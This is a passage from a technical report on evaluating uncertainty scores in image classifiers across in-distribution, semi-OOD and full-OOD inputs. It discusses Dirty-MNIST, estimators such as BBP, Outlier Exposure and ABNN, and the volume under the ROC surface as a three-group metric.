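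Distance scores have a weakness too, because they can give ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs the same value. With a single feature, class centres at 0 and 6, and a standard deviation of 1 in each class, points at 3 and 9 are both three standard deviations from the nearest centre. The point at 3 is ambiguous because it lies midway between the classes, while the point at 9 lies beyond one class and is hardly ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier distance-based method, in which an ambiguous digit between two centres can look as unfamiliar as an image far from every centre.

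### The Dirty-MNIST experiment

Two years before Shen and colleagues proposed their test, Mukhoti and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on clean MNIST digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

*Dirty-MNIST* combines ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones, 60,000 of each for training and 10,000 of each for testing. Each ambiguous digit is made from two MNIST digits. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) encodes each digit as a short list of numbers, the two lists are blended, and the autoencoder decodes the result into an image. Each of these images has several labels, drawn from the class probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. The ensemble's mutual information was used to remove images that resembled no digit.

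Unlike the house numbers (SVHN) used by Shen and colleagues, the middle group was in the classifiers' training data. It is therefore in-distribution, and its uncertainty comes from ambiguity rather than from an unfamiliar style. It still fits their density formula for semi-OOD inputs, whereas SVHN fits their verbal description.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and plotted histograms of softmax entropy and feature density. Softmax entropy separated most clean digits from the more ambiguous ones, but clothing images were spread over the whole range and overlapped heavily with the ambiguous digits. In the network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, feature density completely separated the clothing from the digits, but clean and ambiguous digits overlapped. In the two networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation, the feature densities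 of clothing and digits also overlapped.

The AUROCs for separating all the digits from the clothing follow the histograms:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of about 0.84 for entropy may look respectable, but half of the digits in the comparison are clean and easy. Over two groups of equal size, the AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each group. If entropy separated clean digits from clothing perfectly, it would have to score only about 0.68 on the ambiguous ones to average 0.84. (This is the report's own calculation.)

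No single score separated all three groups, but two scores in sequence did. Mukhoti and colleagues classify an image as OOD if its feature density is low. If the density is high, they classify the image as ambiguous when its entropy is high and as ordinary ID when its entropy is low. The cut-offs can be set from the training set alone. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same three groups as a benchmark. The expected result is low uncertainty on clean digits, high aleatoric uncertainty on ambiguous digits and high epistemic uncertainty on clothing. This also assumes that separating the groups takes more than one score.

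Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that the softmax entropy of a single network can rank images in the wrong order. Suppose an ensemble gives two images the same total entropy of 1 bit, with a mutual information of 0.8 bits for the first and 0.1 bits for the second. The average entropy of the single models is then 0.2 bits for the first image and 0.9 bits for the second, so at least one model is more certain about the first image, even though the ensemble disagrees more on it. Someone who had trained only that model could not detect the error. The order of the regimes in the clustering test may therefore depend partly on which network the experimenter trained.

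### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart

In principle, mutual information should suit the three regimes better than total entropy, because an ambiguous handwritten digit would get a low score and only unfamiliar images a high one. Some evidence supports this. Mukhoti and colleagues used uncertainty scores to select images for labelling from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clean one. Selection by feature density reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selection by softmax entropy peaked at 50% because it kept picking ambiguous digits. Selection by an ensemble's mutual information also worked well. In a small two-class example, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) finds high aleatoric uncertainty where the classes overlap and high epistemic uncertainty where data are sparse, roughly as theory predicts.

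On ordinary image benchmarks, the advantage mostly disappears. For an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC against SVHN of 0.977 with total entropy and 0.972 with mutual information. They attribute this to CIFAR-10 having few ambiguous images, which makes nearly all of the entropy epistemic.

Aldomà and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose steadily with the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, although the two should be able to vary independently. The house numbers were concentrated among the high-entropy images, but many valid CIFAR-10 images also had high entropy, and the house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty. At a given level of aleatoric uncertainty,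 average epistemic uncertainty even fell as the share of house numbers grew. They conclude that a model also needs an estimate of how probable the input is, which they call domain uncertainty. Feature density is an attempt at such an estimate.

Valid estimates can still be correlated, since images can be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. A stricter requirement is *orthogonality*, which means that changing only one kind of uncertainty should leave the estimate of the other unchanged. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests the entropy split above and a method that predicts a Gaussian spread for each logit, and finds that neither separates the two kinds. Toure and Stephens report that no current method fully achieves orthogonality. When they added wrong labels to the training data, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty, their class-by-class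 score reacted less than mutual information did, but only when the whole network was Bayesian from the start. With a pretrained network, both scores got worse.

Larger networks may make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes *epistemic collapse*, in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as the network grows and total uncertainty comes to follow the aleatoric estimate. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part is trained on prediction errors that more data could reduce, and the aleatoric part on lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse.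 The method needs data that show where the labels are ambiguous, but standard MNIST has only one label per image.

The evidence so far favours measuring the two kinds of uncertainty with different tools, as Dirty-MNIST does, over splitting one entropy into two parts. The clustering test does neither, so an intermediate score could come from an unfamiliar style, ambiguity or both.

### How the six estimators are trained

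Shen and colleagues ran the clustering test on six estimators. Five of them use outliers in training, and in these experiments the outliers were ID images with added Gaussian noise.

| Estimator | Source of randomness | Training signal on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BBP | All weights | None |
| OE | None | Equal probability for every class |
| VBOE | All weights | Equal probability for every class |
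| WOODS | None | "Out", within limits on ID errors |
| SDE-Net | Noise added between layers | Large noise |
| ABNN | Weights of small attachments | Large variance in those weights |

**BBP**, short for Bayes by Backprop, is a Bayesian network trained on ID data only. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. To make a prediction, the network draws every weight as $\omega = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. With $\mu = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = -1.2$, for example, the weight is 0.68. Because the formula separates the noise from $\mu$ and $\sigma$, ordinary gradient training can adjust both. It minimises

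$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\omega \mid \mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}} \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the weights and $p(\omega)$ is the prior, their assumed distribution before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ departs from the prior, and the second term measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the ID data. Each weight requires two numbers, which doubles the size of the network.

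This objective has no term for unfamiliar images. The hope is that the sampled networks will give different predictions wherever the training data did not constrain them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that theory guarantees this only for inputs infinitely far from the training data, not for nearer outliers. They argue that Bayesian networks lag behind in OOD detection mainly because competing methods use outliers in training.

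**Outlier Exposure** (OE) is the best known of those competitors. As Salehi and colleagues summarise it, the classifier minimises its usual loss on ID data plus a weight $\lambda$ times a second loss on outliers. When the score is the maximum softmax probability, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution as the second loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{OE}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

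In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) used the same image encoder to compare scores for finding obstacles on the road. Training for high entropy on outliers raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare objects, from 43% to 82% on one benchmark and from 37% to 85% on another. They warn that a model may overfit to the outliers it trained on.

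Training towards a uniform target does not reward the network for scoring semi-OOD and full-OOD images differently. Suppose the training outliers include both a house-number 7 and a frog. For each image, the loss is lowest, at 2.30 (using natural logarithms), when the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1. If the network instead gives the house number a probability of 0.4 for 7 and 0.067 for each other digit, the loss is 2.53. OE therefore penalises the kind of intermediate confidence that the three-group test is meant to detect.

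The two groups can still get different scores, because training never reaches the target exactly and the ID loss pushes the network towards high confidence on familiar digit shapes. If the outliers don't include house numbers, the scores for house numbers also depend on how the network generalises. Any gap between the groups is then a side effect and could easily change with a different set of outliers.

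**VBOE** combines a variational Bayesian network like BBP with OE's training signal. A Bayesian method needs a probability for the data rather than an arbitrary loss, so Kristiadi and colleagues give each outlier all $K$ labels in turn, as if the same picture appeared once as a 0, once as a 1 and so on. The outliers' log-probability is then the sum of $\log p_k(x')$ over all classes and outliers, which is the OE loss with the sign reversed and a different scale. VBOE therefore treats all outliers alike, as OE does. So does an alternative that Kristiadi and colleagues found to work best, which adds a class for "none of these". VBOE may still differ from OE far from all its training data, where the paper's illustrations show OE becoming overconfident again and the Bayesian versions less so.

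**WOODS** learns from unlabelled images that a system might collect after deployment, a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced it, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\mathrm{wild}}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ood}}(g_\theta(x), \mathrm{in})\big]$$

where the detector $g_\theta$ labels inputs "in" or "out". The objective counts how many of the mixed images the detector calls "in", subject to limits on false alarms for known ID images and on classification errors. Without the limits, the best solution would be to call everything "out". Suppose the mixture has 800 ID images and 200 outliers, and the limit allows 5% false alarms. The detector may then wrongly reject only about 40 of the ID images, so it can best lower the count by finding the 200 outliers. Its only two answers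 are "in" and "out", with nothing between them for a house number.

**SDE-Net** adds noise between the layers of the network. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *SDE-Net*, treat these corrections as small steps in time and add a random term, as in a stochastic differential equation:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, t)\,\Delta t + g(x_0)\sqrt{\Delta t}\,Z_k$$

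The *drift net* $f$ does the classifying, and the *diffusion net* $g$ uses the starting features $x_0$ to set the size of the noise $Z_k$. With ten steps of length 0.1, which total one unit of time, the summed noise has a standard deviation of $g(x_0)$. Training makes $g$ small on ID images and large on outliers, up to a fixed maximum. Kong and colleagues made outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and Shen and colleagues later did the same for all the methods.

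SDE-Net is designed to process each image several times. The average entropy of the outputs estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the final state estimates epistemic uncertainty. The clustering test uses only the maximum softmax probability, so it omits the epistemic estimate that SDE-Net was built to provide.

### ABNN and its attachments

**ABNN**, the estimator that Shen and colleagues propose, separates classification from uncertainty estimation. Its *expectation module* is an ordinary network, an 18-layer residual network in their experiments. Small Bayesian *distribution modules* attached to its blocks add noise to the features passing through. ABNN has 0.58 million ordinary parameters plus 0.30 million in the distribution modules, compared with 1.16 million for BBP.

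Each training iteration has three steps:

1. With the attachments frozen, the expectation module learns to classify ID images.
2. With the expectation module frozen, the attachments minimise the KL divergence between their weight distribution $q$ and the posterior given the ID data, much as in BBP.
3. With the expectation module still frozen, the attachments maximise $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between $q$ and a pseudo-posterior given the outliers, with $\alpha = 0.95$.

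The last step makes the noise large. For a weight with mean zero and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence from the prior is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is 0 at $\sigma = 1$, 2.9 at $\sigma = 3$ and 47 at $\sigma = 10$, so maximising it can push $\sigma$ up without limit. The divergence also grows as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, and training starts at the minimum, $\sigma = 1$, so maximising it could move $\sigma$ in either direction. Shen and colleagues argue that the outlier term favours larger $\sigma$, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this at the starting point. The ID step limits the variance. When they combine the two steps into one objective, the prior keeps a weight of $1 - \alpha$, or 0.05. As $\alpha$ varied from 0.5 to 1, ABNN's AUROC stayed between 98.8% and 99.5%.

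ABNN gives its outliers the same uniform pseudo-labels as OE, although Shen and colleagues object to treating all outliers alike. OE minimises the cross-entropy to the uniform label, which pushes the network's prediction for each outlier towards the uniform distribution. The third step of ABNN maximises this cross-entropy, which pushes each drawn network's prediction away from uniform, while the large variance makes different draws favour different classes. In the two-class example, OE trains towards (0.5, 0.5), whereas ABNN trains towards (1, 0) on some draws and (0, 1) on others. The averages are the same, so the clustering test cannot distinguish the two methods, although mutual information could. Averaging a few confident draws also limits how low the score can go. With five draws that each give one class a probability of 1, the largest average probability is at least 0.2.

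Shen and colleagues expect semi-OOD images to get intermediate scores for a different reason. The second step penalises noise in parameters that matter for ID images, so their variance must stay small, while parameters that respond mainly to outlier features can become noisy. An image of a house number would activate some of both, and an image of a frog mostly the noisy ones. This could plausibly explain how intermediate scores arise without intermediate labels, but the argument is informal and their theorems do not cover it.

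The choice of outliers makes this less certain. Shen and colleagues use noisy ID images as a substitute for full-OOD data, but by their own description, a noisy image is semi-OOD if its digit is still legible. In that case, training pushes the model toward high uncertainty on one kind of semi-OOD image, while the later test requires only moderate uncertainty on another.

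## Why no metric is standard, and the ROC surface as a candidate

However an estimator was trained, it gives each image one uncertainty score, and we need a way to judge whether those scores separate the three regimes. The AUROC works well for two groups, but adding a third changes the problem in several ways.

A two-way detector has one threshold, but a three-way detector needs two, $c_1 < c_2$, to separate normal answers, answers with a notice and rejections. The convention of accepting 95% of ID inputs sets only $c_1$.

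The number of possible errors rises from two to six. For a reader of handwritten digits, they have quite different consequences:

| Input | Treated as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | Semi-OOD | Answer with a needless notice |
| Handwritten digit | Full-OOD | Ordinary input rejected |
| House number | ID | Answer without the notice it needed |
| House number | Full-OOD | Possibly readable digit rejected |
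| Frog | ID | A digit reported as if nothing were wrong |
| Frog | Semi-OOD | A digit reported with a notice |

The groups also have an order. With two groups, reversing the score fixes an estimator that ranks them the wrong way round, turning an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. Three groups can be ranked in six orders, and reversing the score fixes only one of the five wrong ones. For example, if handwriting scores lowest, frogs next and house numbers highest, the reversed order is also wrong.

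### What the AUROC leaves out

The simplest way to keep using the AUROC is to pool semi-OOD and full-OOD inputs into one OOD group. Print and animals could then both score 0.8 and the AUROC would still be perfect, as in the earlier example. The reason is that the pooled value is just an average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{ID, semi}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{ID, full}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of semi-OOD images in the pool, and each $A$ on the right is the AUROC of ID against one of the other groups. No term compares semi-OOD with full-OOD. The pooled AUROC also depends on $w$, which is determined by how many images each dataset happens to contain. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 against the house numbers in SVHN and 1.00 against the photographs in CIFAR-10. The pooled value is 0.90 if the two groups are the same size, but 0.86 with the full test sets (26,032 images for SVHN and 10,000 for CIFAR-10).

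The results of Shen and colleagues contain a real case of two estimators that the AUROC can't tell apart. For MNIST against SVHN, SDE-Net and VBOE both have an AUROC of 99.5%. When Shen and colleagues clustered the scores together with those of CIFAR-10 images, SDE-Net put 7,967 of 9,000 house numbers in the cluster with the highest uncertainty. VBOE put none there and 5,929 in the cluster with the lowest. (An AUROC of 99.5% is compatible with this because it depends only on ranks: a house number can score above nearly all the handwriting and still be close to it in value.)

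Most benchmarks report a separate AUROC for each OOD group instead of pooling the groups. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later expanded, set up near-OOD and far-OOD groups for this purpose, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet classifiers and uses four OOD groups. These are near, far, "extreme" (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. Its main measure is still the AUROC of ID against OOD. The ID data and the four OOD groups form ten pairs, and these AUROCs cover only the four pairs that include ID. With three regimes, they would cover two of the three pairs and miss semi-OOD against full-OOD.

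The AUROCs of semi-OOD and full-OOD images against ID images don't determine how well the scores separate semi-OOD from full-OOD images. Suppose every ID image has an uncertainty score of 0.1. Of 100 semi-OOD images, 90 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.05. Of 100 full-OOD images, 95 score 0.5 and 5 score 0.05. The AUROC against ID is 0.90 for the semi-OOD images and 0.95 for the full-OOD images. A random full-OOD image outscores a random semi-OOD image only about 10% of the time, but a reader who saw only the two AUROCs would probably conclude that full-OOD images get the higher uncertainty.

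The AUROCs that benchmarks report often contradict the expected order, in which far-OOD inputs are easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD data and 77.8% on far-OOD data. Group averages can also hide large differences between datasets. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, averages 66.0% on far-OOD data, but its AUROC is 98.2% on MNIST, 42.3% on scenes and in between on the other two datasets.

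*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the three regimes. Its medical benchmarks have covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD groups. The covariate-shifted ID group corresponds to semi-OOD, since its images have a changed form but the same labels. Each group has its own AUROC against ID. The rows below use tissue slides (MIDOG), frames from videos of gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) and brain scans (OASIS-3). ViM combines features with logits.

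| ID data | Score | Shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | MDSEns | 99.2% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| PhaKIR | ViM | 72.4% | 81.1% | 55.3% |
| PhaKIR | Maximum softmax probability | 32.0% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| OASIS-3 | MDSEns | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

In the OASIS-3 row, the shifted images are brain scans from another scanner or another type of MRI, and the far-OOD images are scans of hearts and abdomens. Almost all images in both groups score above the ordinary brain scans, which looks like complete success, but the figures would be the same whether the far-OOD scans scored above, below or level with the shifted ones.

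There is some reason to worry about the order here. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the MDSEns results may be misleading, because much of the method's success comes from detecting changes of form. On the tissue slides, it separated cells from another species and another scanner almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and species. Such a score could easily be higher for a familiar diagnosis in an unfamiliar kind of image than for a new condition in a familiar kind.

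On the surgery frames, the maximum softmax probability does worse than chance on two of the three groups. One cause is the "Grasper" class, in which the classifier's average confidence was 79% on in-distribution images and 94% on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Those instruments looked more like the grasper than like any other class.

### Why no metric has settled

In 2023, Shen and colleagues wrote that for three groups of inputs "there is no widely adopted metric", and used clustering instead. In 2025, *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds* still had to propose its own metric for ID, near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. This metric, the normalized semantic risk (nSR), weights errors by cost.

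A standard metric would require researchers to agree on how to group the inputs, and they don't. *OpenOOD* says that for most tasks, especially image classification, OOD inputs should have no labels in common with the training data. House numbers share their labels with a digit model's training data, so they can't be OOD for that model, and the benchmark has no semi-OOD group. In *OpenOOD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in content, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. For MNIST, the near-OOD group contains pictures of clothing, because these have a similar plain background. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, clothing would be full-OOD, like the frogs.

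Gutbrod and colleagues object to the later practice of adding shifted images to the ID group. They argue that detecting a change of form and generalizing across it are separate abilities that a test should measure separately, and that in medicine a subtle change of form can matter a lot. But they don't apply the rule about labels strictly either. A CT scan and an MRI scan of the same patient's brain have the same diagnosis, so by label the CT scan is only shifted. They put it in the near-OOD group because shrinkage of the brain is harder to see on CT and a classifier trained on MRI would probably be unreliable. The boundary between shifted and near-OOD therefore depends on how well someone expects the classifier to perform. On ImageNet, detection difficulty decides which datasets are near and which are far, so that boundary depends on the detectors themselves. A metric that rewards the right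 order would partly reward agreement with the people who defined the groups.

The six errors also differ in seriousness, and any single metric has to weight them. Plain accuracy weights them equally, and that objection led to nSR. Ranking methods by their results on one group of inputs also involves a judgement about which errors matter most. Gutbrod and colleagues rank by near-OOD AUROC because failures there could lead to misdiagnosis. ViM comes second of 24 methods on that ranking, with an average of 80.7% across the three benchmarks. Averaging their far-OOD figures instead (this report's calculation) puts ViM fourth, behind two methods that it beats on near-OOD data. A hospital concerned mainly with scans of the wrong organ would have good reason to choose differently.

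The remaining reason is mostly habit. The field began with pairs of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that any measure for binary classification works for these, including precision, recall and the F1 score. He also describes a simple way to make OOD data from a single dataset by leaving one class out of training and testing on it, but this produces only inputs from new classes, not semi-OOD ones. Later benchmarks added groups but kept the same measures. Gutbrod and colleagues use OpenOOD's measures but replace accuracy with the F1 score, and Shen and colleagues use those of Hendrycks and Gimpel except in their three-group experiment.

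### The ROC surface

Medicine already has a measure for three ordered groups, the ROC surface. Zhu and Ghosal (2018), in *Bayesian ROC surface estimation under verification bias*, describe diseases with an early phase that may need conservative treatment and a late phase that may need surgery. A doctor with one test result must choose among healthy, early and late, much as the digit reader must choose among an answer, an answer with a notice and a rejection.

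Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the uncertainty scores of a random ID, semi-OOD and full-OOD input, and let $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ be their cumulative distribution functions, so that $F_1(c)$ is the share of ID inputs scoring at most $c$. For thresholds $c_1 < c_2$, the rates of correct classification are

$$p_1 = P(X_1 \le c_1) = F_1(c_1)$$

$$p_2 = P(c_1 < X_2 \le c_2) = F_2(c_2) - F_2(c_1)$$

$$p_3 = P(X_3 > c_2) = 1 - F_3(c_2)$$

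Suppose three ID images score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, three semi-OOD images score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and three full-OOD images score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Thresholds of 0.20 and 0.75 classify two of the ID images, all the semi-OOD images and two of the full-OOD images correctly. Raising $c_1$ to 0.45 classifies the third ID image correctly but misclassifies the semi-OOD image at 0.30. The *ROC surface* plots $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$ for every possible pair of thresholds, so it shows all such trade-offs.

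To summarize the surface, one treats $p_2$ as its height above the square of possible values of $p_1$ and $p_3$. A required $p_1$ fixes $c_1$, a required $p_3$ fixes $c_2$, and the height is the share of semi-OOD inputs that falls between them:

$$p_2(p_1, p_3) = F_2\big(F_3^{-1}(1-p_3)\big) - F_2\big(F_1^{-1}(p_1)\big)$$

The height is zero if the requirements would push $c_1$ above $c_2$. The *volume under the ROC surface* (VUS) is the average height over the whole square, and it has a simple meaning:

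$$\mathrm{VUS} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 p_2(p_1,p_3)\,dp_3\,dp_1 = P(X_1 < X_2 < X_3)$$

The two sides are equal because choosing $p_1$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gives $c_1$ the same distribution as the score of a random ID input, and choosing $p_3$ uniformly gives $c_2$ the same distribution as the score of a random full-OOD input. The average height is therefore the chance that a random semi-OOD score falls between a random ID score and a random full-OOD score.

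This also gives a direct estimate. One forms every triple with one image from each group and takes the share in the right order. If $a_j$ ID images score below semi-OOD image $j$ and $b_j$ full-OOD images score above it, that image is the middle of $a_j b_j$ correct triples. With $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ images in the groups, the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_{n_2} b_{n_2}}{n_1 n_2 n_3}$$

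The nine images above form 27 triples. The semi-OOD image at 0.30 has two ID scores below it and three full-OOD scores above it, so it is the middle of $2 \times 3 = 6$ correct triples. The image at 0.50 is the middle of $3 \times 3 = 9$, and the image at 0.70 is the middle of $3 \times 2 = 6$. In total, 21 of the 27 triples are correct, so the estimate is 0.78. Three groups of 9,000 images form 729 billion triples, but a computer doesn't have to check each one. After sorting the scores, it needs only two counts and one multiplication for each semi-OOD image.

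If the three distributions are identical, all six orders of a triple are equally likely, so the chance level is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for the AUROC. A volume of 0.5 is therefore well above chance. The volume is 1 when the three classes are perfectly separated in the right order, but any other order gives 0, which is below chance even though two thresholds could still sort the inputs without error.

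*Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (Inácio de Carvalho, de Carvalho and Branscum, 2018) analysed how long 245 patients with Parkinson's disease took to connect 25 numbered circles in order. Of these, 170 had no cognitive impairment, 52 had mild impairment and 23 had dementia. The estimated volume under the ROC surface was 0.75, with a 95% credible interval from 0.65 to 0.83. Two other estimates, which smooth the data differently, were 0.70 and 0.67. A small group, such as the 23 patients with dementia, limits the precision of the estimate, however many triples the data contain.

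Rounding can turn many high softmax probabilities into exactly 1, which creates ties, and the estimate counts every tied triple as wrong. AUROC calculations usually count a tie as half. The natural extension is to give a triple half credit if two neighbouring groups tie and a sixth if all three do.

### What ranks keep and what they discard

The volume depends only on the order of the scores, so strictly increasing transformations don't change it. It is the same whether the score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, the negative logarithm of that probability, or a version rescaled for the number of classes. K-means depends on the distances between scores, so its result may change with each of these choices.

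The AUROC has the same property, as the benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues show. Their brain-scan classifier has only two classes, and three of its scores each have AUROCs of 36.95%, 53.50% and 78.45% on the three groups. The scores are the maximum softmax probability, the same probability after temperature scaling (which divides the logits by a constant), and an entropy-like score named GEN. With two classes, all three depend only on the gap between the two logits, so they rank images identically. On the tissue slides, which have three classes, their far-OOD AUROCs differ by up to 1.6 points.

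Because the volume ignores the distances between scores, it can mislead anyone who reads a score as a probability of error. An estimator that gives handwriting 0.010, house numbers 0.011 and frogs 0.012 has a perfect volume, although an uncertainty of 1.2% is far too low for a frog.

The volume under the ROC surface is also convenient for comparing two scores on the same images, such as the maximum softmax probability and the mutual information of an ensemble. Because the scores share images, their errors are related, so separate confidence intervals would be misleading. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Method for U Statistics Based on Multivariate Samples* (Garg, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference between the two volumes directly. The share of correctly ordered triples is an unbiased estimate of each volume, so the difference between the two shares is an unbiased estimate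 of the difference in volume. The method leaves out one observation at a time, records how much this estimate changes, and builds a confidence interval from those changes.

Despite these advantages, two arXiv searches found no use of the ROC surface in OOD or novelty detection, only medical work. The searches didn't cover the rest of the web, so it may have been used elsewhere. There is no technical obstacle to using it. Medical studies often lack a confirmed diagnosis for patients who seemed healthy on the first test, which biases a naive estimate, and Zhu and Ghosal's method is partly designed to correct this. The three-group test doesn't have this problem because the experimenter knows which dataset every image came from.

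### A volume without a fixed order

*Optimal Allocation and Volume Under Surface* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the volume to classes with no natural order. A set of required accuracies, one per class, is feasible if some rule for assigning inputs to classes from their observed features meets all of them. The rule may decide partly at random. The volume is the size of the region formed by all feasible sets.

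Their main result is a formula for this volume that doesn't require tracing the surface. For $K$ classes, let $W_1, \dots, W_K$ be independent inputs from the whole mixture, and let $q_k(w)$ be the density of input $w$ in class $k$ divided by its density in the mixture. Then

$$\mathrm{VUS} = \frac{1}{K!}\,E\left[\max_{\pi}\prod_{r=1}^{K} q_{\pi(r)}(W_r)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of matching the $K$ inputs to the $K$ classes. The formula has a plain interpretation. Take one input from each class, shuffle them and hide the labels. The volume is the best possible chance of restoring all the labels correctly. With three classes it runs from 1/6, when the features carry no information, to 1.

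If a score separates the regimes perfectly but puts full-OOD inputs in the middle, the ordered volume is 0 and the unordered volume of Feng and colleagues is 1. The ordered version is the better test of an uncertainty score, because users will treat a higher score as a sign of a less familiar input. The unordered version measures how much information the score carries about the regime. It can also evaluate several scores jointly, which the ordered surface can't, so it would suit Dirty-MNIST, where entropy and feature density separated the groups only in combination.

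It is harder to estimate because the class probabilities must first be learned from labelled examples of every regime. Feng and colleagues use the learned probabilities only to choose the matching, then check it with the true labels of separate data, which limits the effect of errors in the probabilities.

### Two opposite failures

The volume under the ROC surface doesn't show which classes a model fails to separate. If a model scores semi-OOD inputs exactly like ID inputs and all full-OOD inputs higher, $X_3$ is the largest in every triple and $X_1 < X_2$ holds half the time, so the volume is 1/2. If it instead scores semi-OOD inputs exactly like full-OOD inputs and all ID inputs lower, $X_1$ is always the smallest and $X_2 < X_3$ holds half the time, so the volume is again 1/2. The unordered volume doesn't distinguish these cases either, because in both, one of the three hidden labels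 is certain and the other two can only be guessed.

These two models would behave very differently for a user, since one reads house numbers without any warning and the other rejects all of them along with the frogs. The table adds a third model with milder faults spread over all the groups. Its scores follow normal distributions of equal width, with means 0.91 standard deviations apart. The values were calculated for this report, with equal group sizes for the pooled AUROC.

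| Model | ID vs semi-OOD | Semi-OOD vs full-OOD | ID vs full-OOD | ID vs pooled OOD | VUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores semi-OOD like ID | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Scores semi-OOD like full-OOD | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Some overlap everywhere | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The volume corrects the worst fault of the pooled AUROC, which gives a perfect mark to the model that rejects every house number. But it can't show which error a model makes, as the AUROCs for neighbouring groups can. A benchmark that already has the scores could add the missing AUROC, semi-OOD against full-OOD, with almost no extra work.

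Once both neighbouring AUROCs are available, the volume often adds little. A triple is in the right order exactly when both neighbouring pairs are, which sets a lower limit. There is also an upper limit, because a semi-OOD image with a higher score beats more ID images but falls below fewer full-OOD images. Without ties,

$$A_{\text{ID, semi}} + A_{\text{semi, full}} - 1 \;\le\; \mathrm{VUS} \;\le\; A_{\text{ID, semi}} \times A_{\text{semi, full}}$$

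If both AUROCs are 0.95, the volume under the ROC surface must be about 0.90. The range is wider for weaker scores, so if both AUROCs are 0.60, the volume can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.36.

A single point on the surface, like the volume, cannot distinguish between the two one-sided failures. A natural counterpart to the false-positive rate at 95% would set $c_1$ to accept 95% of ID inputs, set $c_2$ to reject 95% of full-OOD inputs, and report the share of semi-OOD inputs in between. Both failures would score 5%, even though the other 95% of semi-OOD inputs fall below $c_1$ for the model that treats house numbers as handwriting and above $c_2$ for the model that treats them as frogs. Reporting all three shares for each group would show the difference, but that requires a confusion matrix of nine numbers instead of a single score.

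## Clustering the scores and building the confusion matrix

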